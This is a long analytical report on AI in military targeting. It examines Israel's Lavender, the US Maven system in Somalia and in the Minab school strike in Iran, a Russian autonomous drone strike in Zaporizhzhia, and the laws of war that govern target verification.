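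Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account and qualifies others. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior officers had argued about whether the army was scrutinising AI recommendations enough. That month, The New York Times reported that early in the war, mid-ranking officers could decide on strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians.

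*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a Jewish Chronicle opinion piece hostile to Abraham, says that he presents the figure of 20 as blanket permission, whereas the Times describes officers with the authority to decide. The IDF maintains that the number determined which level of command had to authorise a strike, and that each strike still needed its own assessment. The Times found that the army began tightening its rules in early November 2023, and that by late January 2024 nearly all strikes that endangered civilians to target a junior militant needed special permission. Abraham's 2024 article likewise said that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to be bombed in their homes. The reported 20-second reviews therefore date from the early part of the war.

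*NAZA*, released in September 2026, features 24 anonymous Israelis and gives new figures for Lavender. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that one interviewee puts the error rate at 15%, rather than the earlier 10%, and says the system attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 37,000 people, since a person can have several numbers. The same interviewee describes a strike, based on Lavender's analysis, that killed an elderly woman and her family. If she was the person marked, either nobody checked that the target was male or the check failed.

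The newspaper objects that the film gives no date, place or second source for this strike, and that it's often unclear whether speakers took part in what they describe. These are fair criticisms. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the investigation drew on more than 100 sources, including senior commanders who had helped authorise strikes. The reply addresses the complaint that only junior analysts talked, but it doesn't supply the missing details of individual strikes.

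UN bodies have reached severe conclusions about the war without examining the software. UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of Lavender and the Gospel in April 2024, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). In September 2025, a UN commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. The commission inferred intent from Israeli leaders' statements, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, so its finding of intent doesn't depend on how Lavender worked. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war, but they had to rely on others' published accounts of the system. No court appears to have tested the officers' account.

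In June 2026, states were still discussing military AI at informal exchanges in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) made recommendations for those exchanges. Two years earlier, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* had said that nobody could fully judge the reports unless the IDF gave access to its systems.

An independent investigator might not need full access to test the most important claims. The army could show the investigator the several hundred sampled cases, the definition of a Hamas member that its staff applied and the threshold at the time. For a single strike, the investigator would need the man's score, the threshold that day, the evidence that the phone was his and the log of how long an analyst had the file open. If the army didn't keep those records, even its own lawyers can't establish why it carried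 out the strike.

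## Maven in Somalia and Iran

Nobody outside the Israeli army can trace a Lavender strike from the first record to the bomb, but outsiders know more about one American strike. On 28 February 2026, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, but officials involved in it have told Bloomberg how an outdated record of the site passed every review. The US military was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a programme for recognising objects in drone video.

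### From drone video to a map of targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over.

The programme began with computer vision. Contractors trained neural networks on large amounts of video and still images from drones and other sensors. Such networks usually learn from images in which people have marked the objects of interest. Given a new frame, the network draws a box around each object it finds and adds a label, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score.

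Maven's label describes an object but not the people in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

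On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so more accurate object recognition would not have helped the three men. After the detection, somebody had to conclude that the vehicle was a threat, and the published accounts don't give the evidence for that conclusion.

Maven's early recognition was often poor, though. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, writes in her book *Project Maven* that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats these figures from Shabibi's article. It's unclear whether "accuracy" means the share of real vehicles that the network found or the share of its detections that were real. In the first case, the network missed many vehicles. In the second, most of its detections were false alarms,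 which is more dangerous when a commander is looking for something to attack. The figures describe models from about 2017 and can't be used to judge the software of 2026.

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's contribution, does much more than recognise objects. Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots. Behind each dot is information such as the coordinates, the elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. In outline, a target passes through these steps:

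1. Satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports supply data, and computer vision marks objects in the images.
2. The software combines the data on one map.
3. Maven helps planners to choose targets and put them in order of priority.
4. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and "targeteers", who prepare targets for attack, review each proposal.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

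Maven is therefore decision support, even though one system now covers most of the steps leading to a strike. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which states were considering in November 2026, would not apply to it, because the UN definition covers only single systems that both select and strike a target.

How Maven ranks targets in the third step is not public, but the military depends on the system. In March 2026, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them.

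### Claude's part in the targeting

By the start of the war with Iran, Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, earlier reports said that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, has said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information but that people made the final decisions.

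"Suggested" could mean that Claude found new targets in raw intelligence, or that it sorted a list analysts had compiled years earlier. Sorting a list is a much less ambitious task, but the model might pass on an old mistake without anyone noticing. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They think the Minab compound probably came from a list that CENTCOM had built up over decades.

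Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since Maven could have recommended a site that was already on the list. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude was involved.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Somalia was one of the first places where the US military used Maven. Manson reports that the military installed the software in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase for US special forces. The models had first learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. The quotation appears in *Maven's dawn*, the version of Shabibi's article that Airwars published.

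Airwars is a British organisation that records civilian casualties from local reports and other open sources. In November 2026, it and The Intercept compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The last row below follows from the first two.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
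| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes:

```
deaths in 153 strikes at the old rate:    153 × 25/64 ≈ 60
increase from more strikes:                60 − 25    = 35
increase from more deaths per strike:      79 − 60    = 19
```

The rise in harm per strike is less certain than the rise in the number of strikes. The gap between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 is about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points if each strike counts as an independent event, so the true rate may not have changed.

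In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Bot Mutiny reports that Shabibi acknowledges these other causes.

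The timing of the increase also suggests that policy caused it. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after Trump's declaration, which was more than in the previous five years combined. It counted 47 in 2018, so the rate was just under four a month in both periods. By this count, the increase came before Maven, and the strikes continued at much the same rate during Maven's first year. Strikes increased again in early 2019, to 24 in two months, but Maven had been in Somalia for more than a year by then.

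Even so, Maven could have been responsible for some of the deaths. The programme was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If it did, it caused some of the additional strikes, and comparing deaths per strike would hide that effect. The looser rules may also have had more effect once software could supply the targets they allowed.

The casualty counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The lower figure is below the 104 deaths in the four years of the comparison, so the two counts must use different rules. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* says an earlier Airwars report put the minimum for Trump's first term alone at 134. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data on strikes before 2019. A change of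 method in the middle of the second period could affect the comparison, though it's hard to say in which direction.

In the article by Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks by the US or its allies that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

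Shabibi's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate in Somalia, is better supported than any claim that Maven increased harm. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. They can't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Airwars, the Pentagon first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in 2024, after attacks in Iraq. It later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

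### The school in the database

The building in Minab once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The US military had classified it as a naval facility. More than a decade before the strike, the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school called Shajareh Tayyebeh. The base next door remained in use, and some of the pupils were officers' children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

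The change was visible in recent satellite images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial images in which walls and entrances separating the school from the base appear complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who develop targets never learned this.

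The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned of long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years without updating its entry, according to The Decoder.

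The New York Times reported in June 2026 that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school. This doesn't quite fit with the commercial images, which show that the walls and football pitch were already there by 2019. Perhaps the image was older than reported or not sharp enough, or nobody checked it for signs of a school. The Pentagon's report could settle this by giving the image's date and naming whoever last confirmed the classification.

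### A thousand targets in a day

In late February 2026, negotiations between the United States and Iran collapsed, and the Trump administration ordered an air attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve these targets within days, work that would normally have taken much longer.

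The school's old classification then passed through Maven and the human reviews. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders could all have questioned it. Bloomberg's sources said confidence in the classification was high at every stage.

Many reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same record. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of noticing that a site has become a school:

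```
each uses separate evidence:    0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3% of errors survive
all five trust one record:      up to 100% of errors survive
```

The percentages are invented. The second case resembles what officials describe at Minab, where several people reviewed the target but apparently none compared the classification with independent evidence.

The military had procedures that might have supplied such evidence. A civilian-harm team at CENTCOM was supposed to assess the risk to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. He said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to another office, the Civilian Protection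 Center of Excellence, had stopped its work on updating the list.

A separate, optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it for Minab, though a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Reviewers can also ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but they usually do so only after somebody notices an anomaly. People who saw an outdated image and a confident classification had no reason to ask for the comparison.

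On the morning of the strike, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Some parents had already done so when the missiles arrived. Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Associated Press could not independently confirm the number of munitions.

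The death toll also varies:

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, with 157 identified by name | 123 identified |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | – |
| Iranian state media | 168 | – |

The prosecutor's figures come from *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Most of the adults were teachers and other school staff, and several were parents.

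### Three explanations

Officials involved in the investigation blame a combination of failures, including overreliance on AI. They said some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven apparently gave no warning about the school, and the staff may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. The FDA's definition of automation bias covers this kind of mistake.

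Palantir told Bloomberg that other people are responsible for the data in Maven and for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault, the Hindustan Times reports. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with what the officials said, since staff can rely too heavily on a program that works as designed. The important question is what Palantir or their own superiors had told CENTCOM's staff about Maven. If nobody had explained that it didn't check the age of its data, the misunderstanding was easy to foresee.

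After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence" and flag anything that might disqualify a target. This suggests that such a check was technically possible earlier and that nobody had required it, though it doesn't prove that the older version was defective. The tools can use only the data they can access, so if the analyst's note is still in an unconnected system, they would have to detect a school like the one in Minab from new images or public information.

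In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people instead. They thought analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. He argues that AI would probably not make this error, because it can take in far more information than people.

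The first part of this explanation is well supported, and the later accounts agree with it. The second part depends on what the AI is told to do. Software that compares the database with current maps might well have found the school, whereas software that ranks entries from the database would have treated it as a base. Language models may also be worse at this than Albergotti assumes. The Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika reports on tests by the American company Vals AI, in which models chose targets from drone and satellite images. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5, released months after the strike, selected the Minab school 70% of the time. Minval Politika doesn't describe the instructions or what the model knew about the building, so the figure is only a warning that models might make this mistake.

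Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He doesn't blame software. He said targeting had been neglected as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

The explanations differ less than the headlines suggest, because everyone agrees that the record was wrong and they disagree only about who should have noticed. The officials' account deserves somewhat more weight than Albergotti's, because they worked on the investigation, while his sources partly reasoned from how the military normally selects targets. But the officials are anonymous too, and some may prefer to blame software or staff cuts rather than colleagues.

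### The unpublished investigation

CENTCOM ordered the full investigation in March. In September, the officials said that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. EconoTimes still described it as unpublished on 23 October. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

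Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the Minab attack. The officials said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that it had. Members of Congress from both parties have asked for the findings. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when the report is complete.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission's report isn't binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it as evidence.

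### The missing date

If the officials' account is right, the step that failed was the provenance of one entry in a database. Reviewers saw a classification without learning how old the evidence for it was or that an analyst had questioned it. In a better database, the entry might have looked like this:

```
classification:    IRGC facility
last confirmed:    before 2017
newest image used: about seven years old
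open notes:        1 (2019: site has changed, building may be a school)
```

The second line alone should have prompted a lawyer or commander to ask for a new image. It would not have helped them if Palantir had published the formula for ranking targets and everyone at CENTCOM had understood it, because the formula would still have ranked the building as a military base, which it no longer was.

An input check could have caught the error. The school in Minab had a football pitch and a business listing, so a person with a current satellite image, a map and a search engine could probably have found it in a few minutes. At five minutes per target, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. This kind of check won't reveal a school inside an unmarked building.

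Outsiders still can't trace some of the steps that led to the strike. They don't know whether Maven moved the site up the list, what it showed the reviewers or whether Claude processed the entry, so they can't tell how much the software contributed to putting the school among the first day's targets. Whatever the software's contribution, the information needed to remove the school had been in a US government system since 2019.

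## The July 2026 drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front line. Apparently nobody had approved the exact object it was aiming for, whereas several people had reviewed the Minab school as a target before the missiles were launched. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

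The New York Times reconstructed the attack in August, relying on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, summarised the findings. An operator is thought to have programmed the drone, a mass-produced model called Molniya, to fly to the station. Onboard software then picked the final target, probably propane tanks. If so, the Molniya, unlike Lavender or Maven, was an autonomous weapon because it both selected and attacked its target.

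### What the wreckage can prove

The Ukrainian case for autonomy rests mainly on hardware, radio silence and the contents of the onboard computers.

| Evidence | Why it suggests autonomy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no control antenna | No operator could steer the drones by radio | A drone can follow a fixed route without choosing anything |
| About six drones in a group, none transmitting | No operator was watching live video by radio | The same |
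| Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | They can analyse images on board | The computer might only have helped with navigation |
| Unencrypted terrain images and code | The code showed which classes of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | Which object the software chose on 6 July |

*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, makes the point about the antenna. The code is much better evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a list of objects to attack.

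It is less clear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. According to Meduza, officials said they had read data from the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also mentions modules recovered from this attack. But The Insider reports only that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The Ukrainian site Holovne v Ukraini says staff of a Ukrainian security service showed reporters two damaged guidance units. Rzeczpospolita says these came from drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the Times article.

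Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this doesn't show what the software did with them. The company said it sells the computer to students, developers and startups, doesn't offer it in Russia and can't track second-hand sales.

Almost everything else came from the Ukrainian side, as Portal Obronny's *Rosyjski BSP z mikrokomputerem amerykańskiej Nvidii. Walka maszyn?* also notes. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons because it wants other countries to block the supply. But it didn't invent the autonomous Molniya to explain these deaths, because a warning about such drones in the region was reported three days before the strike. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) attributed the warning to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. "A UAV detector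 no longer saves you," he wrote. Detectors that listen for radio signals can't pick up a drone that sends none.

The only Russian comment I would give any weight offers little evidence and predates the strike. On 1 July the state-supported outlet Life.ru (2026) celebrated a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. Its source was Beskrestnov, so the article repeats a Ukrainian claim without confirming it. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and Rzeczpospolita quote no Russian official in their accounts of the reconstruction.

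Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. Her claim is about Russia's programme and would hold even if the fatal drone had been ordinary. To connect the code to the three deaths, an outside examiner would need the computer from that drone, a copy of its memory and a record of who had handled both since 6 July.

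### The area, the class and the object

On the Ukrainian account, people made two of the three decisions that led the drone to its aim point.

| Decision | Who made it | When | What would document it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area: this petrol station | Operators | Before launch | The programmed destination and the stored terrain images |
| The class: propane tanks, for example | Developers | In training | The list of classes and the training images |
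| The object: this particular tank | Software | On the final approach | The camera image and the scores |

Most earlier drones with AI left the third decision to a person too. The operator picked a vehicle or building, and the software only kept the drone on course if jamming cut the radio link. The word "autonomous" doesn't reliably distinguish the two arrangements. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a system that automates 95% of an interception, but the operator still selects the Russian drone to shoot down and gives the command to strike.

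Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Molniya's system as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. By his description, the people who chose what to show the system are responsible for the class of objects it tracked. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' more dramatic view that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war. I doubt that "interpret" is the right word. If the reconstruction is correct, the software compared shapes in a video image with shapes from its training. The people who put tanks on the list and sent the drone there were the ones who had to decide whether a propane tank at a city petrol station is a lawful target.

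The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* describes an explosion at a petrol station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, while a Swedish volunteer was waiting there for a pump. In Zaporizhzhia, Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations since the morning of 6 July, according to the regional governor, quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026). Ukrainian police opened a war crimes case. Prosecutors don't need to know anything about neural networks to ask who sent an explosive drone to a place where people queue for fuel.

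### Three scores in one image

In flight, only the choice of object depends on the network. Image detectors of the kind Project Maven used put a label and a confidence score on each object they find. The network calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each class it was trained to recognize, in many regions of the image of different sizes and positions. The software discards regions with low scores and, where several overlap on one object, keeps the one with the highest score. As with Lavender's scores, a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean the label has an 80% chance of being right.

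Suppose a detector returns three regions from one image of a petrol station. The numbers are invented, and the Molniya's actual rule for choosing among objects isn't public.

| Region | Class | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Propane tank | 0.81 |
| Right | Propane tank | 0.78 |
| Centre | Fuel pump | 0.64 |

If the rule is to take the highest score, the software aims at the left tank. An investigator with the class list can see that tanks and pumps were possible targets and that the software had no category for a bus stop, though it could still misclassify one as a tank. The rule explains why the software chose the left tank, which scored 0.81, over the right one, which scored 0.78, but not how it arrived at those scores. The two tanks could be identical, with the left one in better light or the right one partly behind a parked van. From a slightly different angle, the right tank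 might score higher.

An investigator who had the network and the image could cover up the van, run the detector again and see whether the scores change. Nobody can repeat the calculation without the image, and the accounts of the investigation mention terrain images and code but no saved video from the final approach. The drone transmitted nothing. If the software chose the object on 6 July, that choice is probably untraceable because the calculation is too complex to summarise and its input is gone.

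The Russians who launched the drone may know even less. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said the Russians are training the technology and looking for errors, which they will correct. But a drone without a transmitter can't send back images, and the Ukrainians had the wreckage. Unless another aircraft filmed the attack, the drone's developers would have to learn from news photographs of the damage.

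The class list is still useful to people who live near the targets. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. They don't need to know why a detector would select one tank over another, because they can cover both.

### The building in the way

According to the reconstruction, the three people died because the drone, which was heading for the station, failed to fly over or around a building. It didn't hit a propane tank, and there is no sign that the software mistook the wall or the people below it for one. A complete explanation of the detector's scores would not explain the deaths. Investigators would need to know the drone's height and course in the last seconds, and whether the software had any way to detect an obstacle.

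This part of the story emerged late. On the day of the attack, the regional authorities said that a drone had hit the station grounds, damaged cars and killed two people, the Ukrainian site RegioNews (2026) reported. The third victim died later. The wall may be close enough to the station for both descriptions to fit, but some later summaries omit the wall. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the drone as independently selecting and striking a petrol station. According to the published reconstruction, operators selected the station and the drone missed it, so anyone who relied on the entry would look for the fault in the choice of target.

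Autonomy could still have contributed. An operator with a live picture might have seen the building, or the people, and turned away. This is speculation, because piloted drones also hit walls and jamming can cut off an operator. It also assumes the operator would have wanted to spare the people at a petrol station he had been told to attack. If the flight had succeeded, the drone might have blown up a propane tank next to those people.

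Supporters of military AI argue, as Rzeczpospolita reports, that a well-trained drone can be more precise than an artillery shell or other older munitions because it can assess the scene until just before impact. That is true if the drone's software checks for reasons to stop. A detector trained to recognize only tanks and pumps would not register people near the target. Nobody has published the full list of objects the Molniya's software can recognize, so it isn't certain that people were missing from it, but none of the accounts mentions a function for calling off an attack.

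The three deaths in the Zaporizhzhia strike were less than 1% of the civilian deaths in Ukraine that month. UN monitors verified at least 437 in July, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026). Ballistic missiles, glide bombs and drones with human pilots killed far more people.

### Earlier claims and Ukraine's own tests

Bondar made a narrower claim about the strike than many headlines did. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said that if the findings are confirmed, it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

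The oldest well-known claim comes from a 2021 UN report, which suggested that a Turkish-made quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by New Scientist, notes that the UN report lacked specific data. People have argued ever since about whether the drone chose its own targets and whether it hit anybody.

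Russia's V2U drone, in combat use since February 2025, is a more recent candidate. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), another AI-generated summary, describes attacks on groups of people, including at markets. But the press reports in OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) contradict one another on whether AI controlled the drone at all. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin computer in one V2U, but this evidence has the same limits as it did for the Molniya. Officers sometimes claim much more than a recovered computer can support. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general saying in 2025 that an upgraded Shahed drone "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands".

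Ukraine may have killed people this way two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The manufacturer who supplied the technology told journalists about a 2024 test in which quadcopters flew to an area near the front and switched to "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them with no radio link or video. "Everything it sees will be destroyed," he said. The unit then sent human-piloted drones to check the results, found several dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the quadcopters were responsible.

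Tom's Hardware reports as fact that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. The evidence is weaker than that from Zaporizhzhia. No recording shows the attacks, the manufacturer wasn't present, and Ukraine's defence ministry didn't answer questions about the test. On an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. Even if the quadcopters killed them, nobody can say what the quadcopters recognised before they attacked, and the pictures taken afterwards would have looked much the same if the target had been a wounded man or a medic.

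More recently, Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel storage and military equipment. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him this summer, said no civilians died in those tests, according to the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET (2026). His statement is as hard for outsiders to check as the Ukrainian findings about the Molniya, and stored fuel is a target type in both cases.

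Defence companies told New Scientist in June that Ukraine's authorities still prohibited AI from carrying out the final stage of an attack but were discussing whether to relax the rule. It is unclear how the Crimean tests fit with that prohibition; the government may have exempted them. In an interview with The Washington Post, carried in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, Fedorov argues that Ukraine is fighting for survival and can't risk slowing down while Russia builds drones that need no communication link. He wants Ukraine to develop the technology first and then dictate the rules.

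## What a commander can check before a strike

Under the law of war, the people who plan or order a strike have to verify its target, even if software proposed it. The main rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions), requires them to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They also have to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

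How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. A crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds, while a staff planning to hit a building that has stood in the same place for decades can usually get a new satellite image first. Some strikes have to come early in a war to achieve surprise, but an attacker who decides to hit 1,000 targets on the first day also limits the time for checking each one. Article 57 doesn't settle how far a commander can justify limited checks by citing a deadline that his own side set.

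### Three rules and their reach

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of the protocol | Verification of targets and feasible precautions | States that have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine |
| Article 36 of the protocol | A legal review of every new weapon, means or method of warfare | The same states |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whose design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US Department of Defense |

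The United States, Israel and Iran haven't joined the protocol. Customary law, which applies to all states, imposes much the same duty to take precautions as Article 57, and the United States accepts that duty. It also reviews new weapons under its own policy. These reviews may get faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of reviewers getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

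The US directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objects that nobody has defined "appropriate levels" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the executive branch can also reinterpret or waive such directives without asking Congress. Because the directive is about weapons, it's doubtful how far it applies to Maven, which helps choose targets but doesn't fire at them. Lawyers disagree about whether such software needs a review under Article 36.

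In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg report on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new directive.

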